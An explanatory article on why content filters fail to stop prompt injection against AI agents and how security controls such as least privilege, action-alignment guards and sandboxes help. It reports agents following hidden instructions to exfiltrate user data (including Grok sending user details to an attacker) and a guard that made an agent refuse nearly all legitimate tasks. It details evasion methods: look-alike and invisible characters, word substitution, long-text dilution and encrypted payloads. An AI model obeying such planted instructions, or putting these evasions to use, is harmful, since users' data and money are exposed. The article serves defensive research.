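# Why content filters fail to stop attacks on AI agents, and what security architecture adds

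## Content filters, AI agents and the attacks on them

An AI agent is a language model that works towards a goal by calling tools such as email, a web browser or a command line, usually with the permissions of the person it works for. The model only produces text. To use a tool, it writes a tool call, which is a structured request to do something like search a mailbox or send a message. Ordinary software carries out the request and returns the result to the model, which then continues. Much of what comes back is untrusted content, meaning text that someone other than the user or the developer could have written. For example, anyone who knows an email address can send a message to the agent that reads that mailbox, and some people include instructions for the agent.

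The easiest defence to add is a content filter, a classifier that reads text going into or out of a model and blocks what it scores as harmful or hostile. Vendors sell filters, singly or in sets, as "guardrails". Some are moderation models, trained to recognise harmful subjects such as violence or weapons. Others are injection detectors, trained on examples of attempts to take over a model's instructions. Security controls, which long predate language models, are rules that limit what an agent can do, regardless of the text it reads or writes. Software outside the model enforces them.

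### One task, from request to tool call

Suppose a user asks an agent to check whether the plumber's invoice has arrived and add the due date to the calendar. The request goes into the model's context, which is all the text the model can use to produce its next output. The model issues a tool call to search the mailbox. Software runs the search and adds the invoice email to the context, alongside the request. The model then issues a second tool call to create a calendar entry, and software creates it.

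Suppose the invoice contains an extra paragraph, in white letters on a white background, with a request for any AI reading it to send the user's latest password-reset email to an outside address. The sequence stays the same. The model receives the paragraph with the rest of the email, and if it treats the paragraph as an instruction, its next tool call searches for the reset email and the one after that sends it to the outside address.

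*Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) describes the usual arrangement for agents, in which an injection detector screens each tool output, such as the email, before it enters the context. If the detector flags an output, the deployment either drops it or stops the task and asks a human. Filters can also read the user's request and the model's reply. A security control acts either later, between the model's tool call and the software that would carry it out, or much earlier, when someone chooses which tools and accounts the agent gets.

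A content filter checks whether text looks malicious, while a security control checks whether an action is permitted with the data involved. Suppose an agent is adding an invoice's due date to a calendar, and a hidden paragraph in the invoice tells it to email a password-reset message to a stranger. A rule against sending such mail during a calendar task blocks this even if the attacker has completely fooled the model, because the decision doesn't depend on the invoice's wording. The rule also blocks the email when the user really does want the message forwarded, which is the usual complaint about such rules. It can't stop an attack that uses only permitted actions, such as a hidden paragraph that gets the model to enter the wrong due date.

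Microsoft (2025) divides its own defences in nearly the same way, into probabilistic ones, which lower the chance that an attack works, and deterministic ones, which guarantee that a particular attack cannot work. Microsoft's injection detector, Prompt Shields, is probabilistic, while fine-grained file permissions and blocks on known routes for sending data out are deterministic. The company prefers deterministic defences where possible, but acknowledges that detecting injections deterministically is still an open research problem. A classifier with frozen weights may well be deterministic in the sense that it gives the same email the same score every time, but it lacks a fixed rule that anyone could read beforehand to learn which emails will pass.

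Filtering has also become harder. According to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), the attacks that work best in practice now resemble a con more than a simple order to ignore previous instructions. In one attack that outside researchers reported to OpenAI, the email read like routine follow-up on a restructuring project, and it worked in half of the tests. OpenAI says filters usually miss such messages because catching them means detecting a lie, often without the context needed to expose it. It compares the agent to a customer-service worker who can give refunds. The employer expects some customers to deceive the worker, so a separate system caps the refunds.

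### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and writes a prompt that gets a model to produce what its developer forbids. In a prompt injection, a third party attacks the user by hiding instructions in content the agent reads, so that the agent serves the third party while using the user's permissions. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, introduced this attack as "indirect prompt injection" and tried it on real products, including Bing Chat, Microsoft's search assistant at the time. Bing Chat could read the page open in the user's browser, and text on that page could steer it even when human visitors couldn't see the text.

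Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection" in 2022, has complained for years that people use it to mean jailbreaking, and Willison (2024) explains the difference. According to *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025), developers who confuse the two conclude that prompt injection is somebody else's problem, since a rude or dangerous reply embarrasses the company that made the model. But when an attacker uses prompt injection to steal mail through a mail assistant, that is a problem for the assistant's developer. Usage remains unsettled. Pillar Security, a vendor, notes that two standard references, the OWASP list of top risks for language-model applications and the MITRE ATLAS catalogue of attacks on AI, classify jailbreaks as a form of prompt injection. A product that promises "prompt injection protection" may therefore be designed to stop either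 kind of attack.

The difference affects what a filter can detect. A request for instructions to build a weapon has a harmful subject no matter who makes it, and a moderation model can learn to recognise that subject. But whether a request to forward an email is an attack depends on who wrote the request and whose email it is, and a filter may be unable to tell either from the text alone.

### The confused deputy

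Computer security had a name for this pattern long before language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a program that someone tricks into using its authority on their behalf. The paper tells what Hardy called a nearly true story, set at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users could run a compiler, a program that translates source code, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also recorded usage in the system's billing file, so, unlike ordinary users, it had permission to write to that file.

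UT Austin's lecture slides *The Confused Deputy* describe the attack. A user tells a compiler to write its debugging output to the billing file. The operating system checks whether the compiler may write there, the check succeeds, and the debugging text overwrites the bills. The check works as designed, but the compiler has both its own authority and the user's, and it uses its own to write to a file that the user named.

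An agent with a mailbox is a deputy of this kind. The sender of the invoice has no right to read the user's mail or to write in the user's name. The agent has both rights, and if the software only checks whether the agent may send mail, the check succeeds. Hardy's compiler was curable, though, because a conventional program can keep track of where a file name came from and apply only that person's rights to it. (The paper's subtitle mentions one cure, "capabilities", which bind the name of a resource to the right to use it.)

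A language model keeps no such record. As Willison describes it, the developer's instructions, the user's request and the retrieved email all end up in a single sequence of tokens, the fragments of words that a model processes. Developers put markers between the parts and train models to treat the parts differently, but the markers are also tokens, and training only makes a model likely to respect them. In *When Guardrails Aren't Enough*, a 2025 talk at the Black Hat security conference, Brauchler concluded that a model should be trusted only as much as the least trusted input it receives. His example is a shopping assistant that can look up the weather and buy products. The user asks for the weather, and the weather service returns a forecast that includes an instruction to order a hundred books. The assistant already has the tool it needs to place the order.

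### The comparison with SQL injection

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's technical authority on computer security, published a more general version of this argument in December 2025. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, the centre's technical director for platforms research, disputes the comparison between the two attacks, which comes naturally to people who secure websites.

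SQL is the language in which programs query databases. In an SQL injection, an attacker types SQL into an ordinary field on a web page, and a careless program pastes it into a query, which the database executes. Parameterised queries prevent this by sending the query's structure and the user's values to the database separately, so that the database never interprets a value as a command. This works because a database treats commands and data differently. David C argues that a language model has no such distinction to enforce, because it only predicts the next token from the tokens so far. Injection detectors, special training and markers around the data all try to impose the distinction on a technology that lacks it. He thinks it very possible that prompt injection will never be fixed as completely as SQL injection was, and he prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy".

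David C therefore advises designers to assume that an attacker who reaches the model can do whatever the model's tools can do, and to put their main effort into deterministic safeguards on actions. He passes on a rule of thumb from an exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. An organisation would not give an unknown sender access to privileged tools, so a model reading that sender's email should not have access either. He warns specifically about lists of forbidden phrases, because attackers can reword an instruction endlessly. Logs of failed tool calls are more useful, since an attacker will probably need several tries to get the wording right and the early failures may appear there. Where an organisation cannot tolerate the remaining risk, he suggests that a language model may be the wrong tool.

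This is an argument against a guarantee. It leaves open how rare successful attacks might become, and the evidence on that has changed since he wrote. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on browser agents running Claude Opus 5, a 2026 model from the AI company Anthropic, succeeded in none of 129 test scenarios. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) gives figures from a broader benchmark, in which attackers succeeded against the model 0.2% of the time with one attempt and 2.0% within fifteen. Against the most robust model from any other company, they succeeded 16.5% of the time within fifteen attempts.

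These large improvements come from the model itself, with no filter or rule. But zero successful attacks in 129 scenarios is still compatible with a true success rate of about 2%, even if the scenarios were a random sample of what attackers will try, and attackers do not choose their attacks at random. Willison (2026) roughly agrees. He accepts that training has made injections much harder to pull off, but he still would not deploy a system in which one could do irreversible damage, because 6,000 failed attempts do not prove that a more sophisticated attacker would fail.

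### The lethal trifecta

Data theft is a common kind of damage, and an agent is exposed to it if it has all three parts of what Willison calls the lethal trifecta: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. Such an agent can pick up an attacker's instruction, fetch private data and send it to a place the attacker can read, which is called exfiltration. The invoice agent has all three parts. So did a connector Willison cites for GitHub, the code-hosting site. It could read public bug reports that anyone may file, open private code, and post proposed changes publicly.

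Removing any one of the ingredients prevents this kind of theft, but it is easy to overlook a way out, even though that often looks like the easiest ingredient to remove. Microsoft lists several routes that need no email tool. If a chat window displays images from the web, the model can include an image whose address contains the stolen text, and the user's browser sends that text to the attacker's server when it requests the image. A link does the same once the user clicks it. If an agent has tools, whether it calls one can leak a single bit to an outside observer. In EchoLeak, one email made Microsoft's Copilot exfiltrate files, according to UT Austin lecture slides on agent safety. A sandbox, which is an isolated environment that restricts the files and network addresses a program can reach, can close many of these routes at once.

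The trifecta doesn't cover other harms. For example, Brauchler's shopping assistant can waste the user's money without access to private data. OpenAI uses a wider test that covers both cases. Under this test, an attacker needs a source, which is a way to influence the agent, and a sink, which is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context, such as sending information, following a link or using a tool.

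### How researchers score a defence

The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that reach the attacker's goal, but the two rates below can't be meaningfully compared because they define that goal differently. *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) counts an attack as successful if the detector lets the text through, whether or not any model would obey it. The security firm Gray Swan ran a public contest with a much stricter definition, under which the agent had to carry out the harmful action and also hide it from the user. In that contest, 464 participants made more than 272,000 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 attempts, about 3%, succeeded.

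The other measure is utility, the share of legitimate tasks that an agent still completes with the defence in place. A defence that blocks everything reduces the attack success rate to zero, but the agent then completes no legitimate tasks either. Results also depend on whether the test is static, with a fixed set of attacks, or adaptive, with attackers who revise their text until it gets past the defence being tested. Static tests overstate how well a defence works, so Liu treats the detection rates in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, all from static attacks, as upper bounds.

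Many studies in this field use AgentDojo, a test environment that Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (*AgentDojo*, 2024) built at ETH Zurich and the company Invariant Labs. It simulates an office workspace, a Slack messaging account, a travel agency and a bank. Each has user tasks, such as paying a bill from a file, and injection tasks, such as sending as much money as possible to the attacker's account. The first version had 97 user tasks and 27 injection tasks, and pairing every user task with every injection task in the same environment gave 629 security cases. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) reports that there are now more than 900.

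The attack text goes where an outsider could plausibly have written it, such as the body of an email. When the agent has finished, fixed code checks the simulated accounts to see whether the bill is paid and whether money went to the attacker. The designers avoided using a language model as judge because a good injection might take over the judge too. They report benign utility (tasks solved when nobody attacks), utility under attack (tasks solved with no malicious side effects) and the targeted attack success rate (cases where the attacker's goal was achieved).

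The 2024 experiments already included a small trial that compared filtering with restricting the agent's tools, on an agent that ran OpenAI's GPT-4o. An injection detector from the company ProtectAI reduced successful attacks, but it flagged so much harmless content that utility dropped significantly. In the alternative, the model chose its tools before it read any untrusted content and could use only those. This is a crude form of least privilege, the principle of giving a program only the permissions its present task needs. It cut the attack success rate to 7.5%, mainly because many user tasks only require reading, while the attacks require sending or changing something. The restriction cannot help when the tools needed for the task are also enough for the attack, as they were in 17% of cases. It also would not stop text in a hotel listing from influencing the agent to recommend that hotel.

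### Two sums

High detection rates can mislead when attacks are rare. If a detector catches 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless items, then in a million items of text, 100 of them hostile, it would catch about 95 attacks and wrongly flag about 10,000 harmless items (false positives).

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Harmless | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
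| All | 10,094 | 989,906 | 1,000,000 |

Fewer than one alert in a hundred is real, because harmless text far outnumbers attacks, and five attacks still get through. Willison often sees guardrails advertised as catching "95% of attacks", which he calls a failing grade in web security. Shire and Kim did the same calculation with the error rates they had measured. Their strongest detector's alerts were correct 89% of the time with nine harmless items per attack, but only 7% of the time with 999 per attack, a ratio they consider realistic.

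A false alert inside an agent usually stops the user's task instead of just adding a line to a log. Liu replayed the correct tool calls for AgentDojo's tasks with no attack present and ran fifteen detectors on the outputs. One of them, PIGuard, gave the maximum injection score to a bank's message that a password had been updated. It flagged 29.5% of these harmless outputs. Since an agent reads three or four outputs per task on average, that would have stopped 59.8% of the tasks.

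A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but lets more attacks through. With false positives held to 1%, PIGuard caught 95.1% of the attacks in BIPIA, a benchmark whose inputs were part of PIGuard's training data, but only 2.1% of those in AgentDojo. A 2026 detector from Horizon-Labs, which its developers trained on agent-style inputs, did better on AgentDojo. It caught 82.2% of the attacks at the 1% level and flagged none of the harmless outputs at its default setting. On BIPIA, it caught 37.7%.

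Repeated attempts also raise an attacker's chance of success. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of working, the chance that 100 attempts all fail is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37%, so the attacker succeeds at least once about 63% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, as older figures for Claude Opus 4.5 show. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives success rates of 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% for ten and 63% for a hundred. That is a steep rise, but independent attempts at 4.7% would have reached 38% after ten and 99% after a hundred, so some scenarios evidently hold out however many attempts the attacker makes.

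Safeguards make repeated attacks less likely to succeed but don't stop them. For the next model, Opus 4.6, VentureBeat reports that when the agent worked through a graphical interface, attackers had broken through by the 200th attempt in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them, while in a constrained coding environment all 200 attempts failed. By contrast, repeating an attack doesn't improve its chances against a fixed rule that forbids the action, though every attempt that uses a gap in the rule succeeds until someone closes it.

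An attack success rate is therefore hard to interpret without the number of attempts, which only some companies publish. A 2026 VentureBeat comparison found that Anthropic had tested Opus 4.8 in four kinds of setting and, for three of them, showed how the success rate rose with repeated attempts. OpenAI gave a single score for GPT-5.5, in one kind of setting and against known attacks. Google had published no prompt injection results for its Gemini 3 models.

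## A moderation model against poisoned tool descriptions

Llama Guard is a free moderation model from Meta that developers can run alongside a chatbot. *Agent Safety From Within* (2026) still lists it among the mainstream open-source guards. Meta has published a list of what the model should recognise, and researchers in Beijing have since tested Llama Guard against an attack that mostly falls outside that list.

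### What Llama Guard judges

Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) presented the first version in *Llama Guard* as a safeguard for conversations between people and AI. They started from a small Llama 2 model and collected 13,997 prompts, each with a response. Meta's red team, whose usual job is to attack the company's own models, labelled every prompt and response as safe or as one of six harms: violence and hate, sexual content, illegal weapons, controlled substances, self-harm, and criminal planning. They trained the model on three quarters of this material.

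The model receives a list of forbidden categories, the conversation, and an instruction to judge either the user's last message or the chatbot's. The first word of its output is "safe" or "unsafe", and after "unsafe" it lists the categories the message violates. Software can then block any message labelled unsafe. Microsoft's *Llama Guard 3 8B*, a catalogue page for a later version, describes a finer method that uses the probability of the word "unsafe" as a score and blocks anything above a threshold the developer picks.

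Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* lists fourteen default categories for Llama Guard 4. Most concern things a chatbot should not write, such as hate, defamation, election falsehoods or help with chemical weapons. A few are closer to what an agent might do. "Non-violent crimes" includes hacking and malware, and "code interpreter abuse" covers attempts to gain extra privileges or break out of a sandbox such as a container.

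The template has places for the user's and the agent's messages, but none for text from a tool. The training also taught the model to ignore harms not on its list. In some examples, Inan and colleagues deleted the violated category from the list and changed the correct answer to "safe". This lets developers switch categories on and off, but an instruction outside every listed category should then be classified as safe, whatever damage it would do. Developers can write their own categories, though the model would still have only the text to judge by.

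### The manual as a way in

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in 2024, standardises how agents find and use tools. Developers run tools on MCP servers. When an agent connects, the server sends a list with each tool's name, arguments and a description in plain language. The agent's software puts this list, which a third party wrote, into the model's context, and the model reads the descriptions to decide which tools to use and how.

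In tool-description poisoning, the attacker puts a request in a tool's description and phrases it as a routine requirement, such as a check to complete before using the tool or a log to upload afterwards. The tool's code may be harmless. The attacker can publish a new tool with such a description or alter the description of a tool people already use.

A poisoned tool description is in the agent's context from the start and stays there at every step, whereas a hostile email enters only when the agent opens it. The description can also cause the agent to misuse other tools. *Think Twice Before You Act* (Shi, Wang et al., 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to move money between two accounts. The description of an unrelated backup tool adds a supposed verification step, and the agent emails the account details to an outsider without calling the backup tool.

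### What happened with the filter on

*When the Manual Lies* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 32 poisoned tools. The planted requests fall into six groups: running commands, injecting code, leaking sensitive information, misusing email and web requests, tampering with files, and bypassing permissions. The user asks for something ordinary, such as a summary of a document, and an agent program called Cline carries out the task in a sandbox that also contains legitimate tools. Scripts then collect the changed files and logs, and a person checks whether the planted side effect occurred, which is stronger evidence than a language model's opinion of the transcript.

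They ran every case five times on each of eight models, for 160 runs per model. The attack success rate, the share of runs with the planted side effect, ranged from 72% for Qwen3 32B to 99.7% for GPT-4o. User command completion, the share of runs in which the user also got what they had asked for, was above 91% for every model, so most victims would have had no reason to suspect anything. Altered descriptions of familiar tools worked more often than new tools from the attacker (95% against 83%). All eight models predate the 2026 models that resist injections far better, and the rates depend heavily on the set-up. When Shi and colleagues poisoned only rarely used tools in AgentDojo, 43% of the attacks on GPT-4o succeeded.

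Liu and colleagues then switched on filters based on Llama Guard for two of the models.

| Model | Attack success without filter | With filter | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.7% | 84.4% | −15.3 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (preview) | 98.0% | 99.8% | +1.8 points |

The paper reports the changes as per cent, but they are percentage points, which makes little difference with starting values so close to 100%. On GPT-4o, the filter prevented about 25 successful attacks in 160 runs, equivalent to five of the 32 cases. On Gemini, successful attacks rose by about three. If all the runs were independent, chance alone would produce a gap of that size roughly one time in four. The five repeats of each case are not independent, which makes such a gap even more likely. The last digit is also unreliable, since no whole number of successes in 160 runs gives 99.8%. The evidence that the filter made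 Gemini worse is therefore very weak, but the filter clearly didn't help.

### Measured results and conjectures

Liu and colleagues call this outcome the "Firewall Fallacy". For GPT-4o, they argue that guards look for keywords or open malice and pass a poisoned description as normal operation because it presents the harmful action as something the tool needs. For Gemini, they suggest that the guard's prompt interfered with the model's built-in refusals.

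The paper reports attack success rates but no measurements that would test either explanation. It doesn't give Llama Guard's verdicts on the 32 descriptions, or specify which version was used or which text the filter read. If the filter read only the user's harmless request, it never received the poisoned description, and the result would reflect where the filter was placed rather than how well it detects attacks.

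The keyword part of the explanation also doesn't fit Llama Guard well, because Llama Guard is a language model that reads whole messages. The explanation for Gemini requires Llama Guard's prompt to enter the agent's context, which would be unusual because Llama Guard normally runs as a separate model. Gemini had also resisted only about 2% of the attacks without the filter, so there were few refusals to interfere with.

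Some of the 32 cases do involve subjects on Meta's list, such as gaining administrator rights or planting a backdoor. These may be the ones the filter stopped on GPT-4o, but the paper has no breakdown that would show whether they are.

*ToolSafe* (Mou, Xue and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence for the general idea. It showed guard models individual tool calls from recorded agent runs and compared their verdicts with labels. The table gives the share of unsafe calls that each guard caught. In the AgentHarm runs, the user asks for something harmful. Injected instructions are a main source of the unsafe calls in the ASB and AgentDojo runs.

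| Guard | AgentHarm | ASB | AgentDojo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 81% | 15% | 22% |
| Qwen3Guard, another moderation model | 85% | 8% | 2% |
| TS-Guard, trained on agent runs | 97% | 94% | 89% |

Llama Guard was right about 75% of the AgentDojo calls, but 71% of the calls were safe, so a filter that passed everything would have scored nearly as well. These verdicts are on tool calls, not tool descriptions, so they don't prove what happened in the GPT-4o test. They do support the view that a moderation model recognises a harmful request but mostly misses a harmless-looking one from the wrong person.

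### One sentence from two senders

A shop owner might tell an agent to "Send a copy of every new invoice to the bookkeeper", followed by an email address. The agent should do it, because the address belongs to someone the owner hired. But if the same sentence appears in the description of a currency converter, the address belongs to whoever wrote the description, and following the instruction would send that person the shop's customer names and prices.

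A classifier that reads only the sentence must give it the same score both times. Blocking it prevents the owner from delegating a routine chore, but allowing it lets the attacker get the invoices. Moving the threshold doesn't help. Meta's categories don't help either, because the sentence describes no crime and contains no private information itself. The harm depends on who asked, whose data the action uses and where the data goes.

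Giving the filter the sentence's source would help but would not be enough, because tool descriptions are supposed to contain instructions. A payment tool's description may legitimately require an identity check with a different tool first. Shi and colleagues raise this objection to scanners that reject any description mentioning another tool. Such scanners remove legitimate tools and still miss attacks that never name the tool they target.

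### Guards that compare the action with the request

Llama Guard was not built to catch poisoned tool descriptions. *AgentTrust* (2026) describes it as a general-purpose content moderator that is "not action-aware". Its verdict on a command that deletes a whole disk depends on the surrounding text and does not take into account that the deletion is irreversible. *DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) also distinguishes content moderation from action safety. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter developed at Uber that checks whether messages fit an agent's intended job, and it states that tool poisoning was outside the threats tested. The "Firewall Fallacy" can therefore be read as a finding about one badly chosen product. Checking whether a tool description's requests are relevant to the user's task may work better. In a few runs logged in *When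 the Manual Lies*, mostly with Claude models, the agent refused because the description asked for something irrelevant to that task.

Meta built a guard called AlignmentCheck on that principle. *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) combines it with an injection detector and a code scanner. After each step of the agent, AlignmentCheck gives a second language model the user's request, the agent's earlier steps and the action the agent has just chosen. The second model judges whether the action serves a goal the user did not set. AlignmentCheck leaves out the tools' outputs, which makes it harder for an attacker to address the guard directly. In one recorded run, a user wanted feedback sent to two colleagues about their websites, and the guard raised an alarm when the agent opened a third site that the request didn't mention.

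Shi and colleagues designed a separate guard, Tool-Guard, against poisoned descriptions. Before each tool call, a language model checks whether the tool suits the user's task and whether the arguments, such as a recipient or an account number, come from the request or from earlier results. If a call fails this check, Tool-Guard moves the tool to a separate list and has the agent plan again with each list on its own, so a poisoned description on one list cannot influence calls to tools on the other. The checks account for most of the blocked attacks. Separating the tools helps the agent complete more tasks. When nobody attacked, GPT-4o completed 72% of its tasks with the full system and 56% with the checks alone.

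The results below all come from AgentDojo. When the guard flags an action, TS-Flow, a method by Mou and colleagues, passes that feedback to the agent so that it can choose another action, whereas LlamaFirewall stops the task.

| Guard and test | Attack success, without and with guard | Tasks completed, without and with guard |
|---|---|---|
| AlignmentCheck alone, stored runs of ten models (Chennabasappa and colleagues) | 17.6% → 2.9% | 47.7% → 43.1% |
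| LlamaFirewall, GPT-4o (Mou and colleagues) | 56.2% → 3.0% | 26.9% → 24.5% (under attack) |
| TS-Flow, GPT-4o (Mou and colleagues) | 56.2% → 1.2% | 26.9% → 42.8% (under attack) |
| Tool-Guard, GPT-4o, poisoned descriptions (Shi and colleagues) | 43.3% → 2.1% | 76.3% → 72.2% |

These reductions are much larger than Llama Guard's, although only the last row involves poisoned descriptions. The first row covers only one type of attack, in recordings that nobody had adapted to the guard. LlamaFirewall did less well on ASB's indirect injections, leaving GPT-4o with an attack success rate of 19%.

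These checks slow the agent and can block legitimate tasks. In two sample checks, AlignmentCheck took 0.9 and 1.5 seconds. It needs a large model, because small ones blocked so much legitimate work that the agent was of little use. Tool-Guard made tasks take about 3.7 times as long in tests with GPT-4o-mini. DreamGuard replaces the language model with a small network that keeps a running summary of the agent's steps, and Lin and colleagues report that each check takes 25 milliseconds. In their live test, it reached a safety rate of 73% and preserved 90% of utility.

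The share of tasks lost to moderation also varies between studies. *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026) tested TS-Guard, the model behind TS-Flow, in a different agent framework. The agent refused in 89% of cases under direct injection and 95% under indirect injection, and it completed about 1% of its tasks.

A model still has to judge whether an action fits the request, and many actions can fit a vague one. AlignmentCheck is instructed to pass actions that are related to the user's goal but not directly aligned with it, so an attack that stays close to the task should get through. Tool-Guard also wrongly blocked some legitimate tasks, such as summarising an article and sending it to a colleague. Shi and colleagues think it did so because these tasks resembled the attacks. When they let automated attackers revise the tool descriptions to get past the checks, at most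 2 of 97 attacks succeeded. But that test used GPT-4o-mini, on which the same attacker succeeded only 15 times with no defence, so the guard had little chance to fail.

Tool-Guard accepts an address as legitimate if it has appeared in an earlier tool result. An attacker who could also email the user might get an address into a tool result that way, but the experiments don't test this because their attacker controls only tool descriptions.

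*TRUSTDESC* (2026) discards the supplied description and generates a new one from the tool's code, without judging the attacker's wording. A request that appears only in the original description therefore never reaches the agent. This requires access to the code, which people usually don't have when they connect to a tool on another company's server.

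## Six guardrail products tested with disguised text

Llama Guard did poorly against poisoned tool descriptions partly because it was the wrong product for the task. Injection detectors appear to be the right one. In *Bypassing Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Detection in LLM Guardrails*, Hackett, Birch and colleagues (2025) tested whether such detectors still recognise an attack after someone has disguised its text. The researchers work at Lancaster University and Mindgard, an AI security company. They published in April 2025, so the results describe the products as they stood then.

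### Altered characters and substituted words

The test covered Microsoft's Prompt Shield, two versions of a free detector from Protect AI, Meta's Prompt Guard, a detector from Vijil, and Nvidia's NeMo Guard Jailbreak Detect. Several are tiny by current standards. Prompt Guard has 86 million parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), and Protect AI's detectors have 184 million. Anyone can download five of the six and see the exact score each gives a text, but Prompt Shield runs on Microsoft's servers and returns only a verdict.

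Hackett and colleagues took 476 prompt injections and 78 jailbreaks from public collections and disguised them using 20 methods. Twelve altered the characters, for example by swapping letters for look-alikes, adding invisible characters, or storing the whole text in characters that a screen doesn't display. The other eight used software to find the words that most affected the detector's result, replace them with synonyms or misspellings, and choose further changes based on the detector's response.

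The table shows the share of injections that each detector classified as benign, averaged over the methods in each family. NeMo Guard is missing because it only detects jailbreaks.

| Detector | No disguise | Altered characters | Substituted words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Shield | 41% | 72% | 63% |
| Protect AI, version 1 | 62% | 77% | 95% |
| Protect AI, version 2 | 16% | 20% | 68% |
| Prompt Guard | 0.2% | 70% | 3% |
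| Vijil | 1% | 88% | 15% |

The first column is not perfectly comparable with the others. Its percentages correspond to whole numbers of prompts only if the set contained 650, the size of the collection before Hackett and colleagues removed the jailbreaks.

Prompt Shield missed 72% of the injections with altered characters, but it also missed 41% with no disguise, so the disguise accounts for less than half of its failures. Prompt Guard and Vijil caught nearly all the plain-text injections but missed most of them when the characters were altered. No detector did well against both kinds of disguise. Running Prompt Guard alongside the second version of Protect AI's detector would catch many injections of both kinds, but it would also produce both products' false positives. One method, which hides text in characters that don't display, got every prompt past every detector.

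Results were similar for jailbreaks with altered characters, with average miss rates between 51% and 92%. Substituting words mostly worked less well for jailbreaks. Hackett and colleagues think this is because jailbreaks tend to be long, so changing a few words makes less difference.

Microsoft keeps Prompt Shield's scores secret, but this gave only limited protection. Hackett and colleagues used Protect AI's free detector to list the most influential words, then used that list to attack Prompt Shield. Seven of the eight methods got more injections through with the list than without it, in some cases by about ten percentage points.

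### Whether the disguised prompts still worked

The study counts an attack as successful if the detector labels the altered prompt benign, but a real attack must also work on the model behind the detector. Hackett and colleagues placed the detectors in front of GPT-4o-mini and checked whether altered prompts kept their function, but they give no success rates for the model and list this as a limitation. In one of their examples of a successful evasion, the software replaced "sensitive" with "specific" in a request to a health chatbot for information about a patient. A doctor might type the new version, so a detector could reasonably pass it.

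The miss rates therefore overstate how often any one disguise would lead to harm. But they are averages across methods, and a real attacker can pick the most effective one.

Hackett and colleagues began telling the vendors about the evasions in February 2024 and finished in April 2025. They thank the vendors for a smooth process but report no fixes. Meta has since released Prompt Guard 2. A 2026 study tested it and the second version of Protect AI's guardrail against a different kind of attack, so its results can't show whether the old disguises still work.

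### Long texts

Both kinds of disguise exploit a mismatch between the detector and the model, which each convert the input into tokens and interpret them according to their own training. A small detector may get nothing useful from a character that was rare in its training data, while the large model behind it has trained on far more varied text and recovers the sentence. The detector's verdict may be sensible for its own interpretation of the text, but the model acts on a different one.

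A guardrail and the model it protects also differ in how much text they can process at once. Prompt Guard 2 reads 512 tokens at a time, while a large model may read hundreds of thousands. The usual workaround is to cut a long text into pieces, score each one, and block the whole text if any piece scores above a threshold. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) exploited this in *Prompt Overflow* by spreading the words that reveal a malicious prompt thinly through a long, harmless text. No single piece contains enough of them to exceed the threshold, but the model reads all the pieces together.

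They tried this on the second version of Protect AI's detector, two sizes of Prompt Guard 2, and a small IBM filter for toxic language. To make the comparison fair, they tested each filter only on prompts it had caught in their short form, between 890 and 1,510 per filter. With passages from *Pride and Prejudice* as the harmless text and the malicious words at their sparsest, 92% of the prompts got past Protect AI's detector and all of them got past the other three. When a repeated meaningless word replaced the novel, Protect AI's detector caught every prompt, apparently because it treats fluent prose as a sign of safety.

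Developers often make the pieces overlap, so that a phrase cut in half at one boundary appears intact in the next piece. Overlap helped a little when the malicious words stayed together, reducing the share of prompts that the larger Prompt Guard 2 missed from 61% to 50%. When the words were far apart, it missed more than 99% with or without overlap, because the pieces were too small to contain enough of them.

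The evidence on how models respond to the disguised requests is much weaker. Gemini 3 Pro recognised the malicious request in all 200 cases, but a refusal that mentioned the request counted as recognition, so this doesn't show that it complied. The examples of compliance came from two models with weak safety training, and one of the replies to a question about antibiotics is about copyright law. A well-trained model may refuse much of what gets past the filters. That is less reassuring for prompt injection, where the request may be as ordinary as forwarding a file. The study also didn't test agents with tools.

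### Grok and Manus

An agent that can run code widens the mismatch because it can decode text that no classifier could read. In August 2026, the security company Adversa AI published such an attack on xAI's assistant, Grok. Its researcher Rony Utevsky developed the method, according to SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* (2026).

Adversa AI's *Zero-click Grok data theft* (2026) describes an attack in which a user asks Grok to summarise a web page that contains encrypted text and the means to decrypt it. To a filter that classifies text, the encrypted part is a string of random-looking characters. Grok decrypts it by running a program in its sandbox, and the program's output contains the attacker's instructions. In the demonstration, Grok followed them without warning the user or requiring a click. It put the user's name, approximate location, subscription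 level and prompts from the conversation into a web address and opened it, which sent the data to the attacker.

Adversa AI reported the attack to xAI on 3 June and could still reproduce it on 19 August. It thinks the attack works because a model trusts the output of its own program more than text from a web page. That is plausible, but the demonstration doesn't rule out other causes. Adversa AI also leaves open whether a weaker encoding would have got past the same filters, so the case doesn't show that the encryption was necessary.

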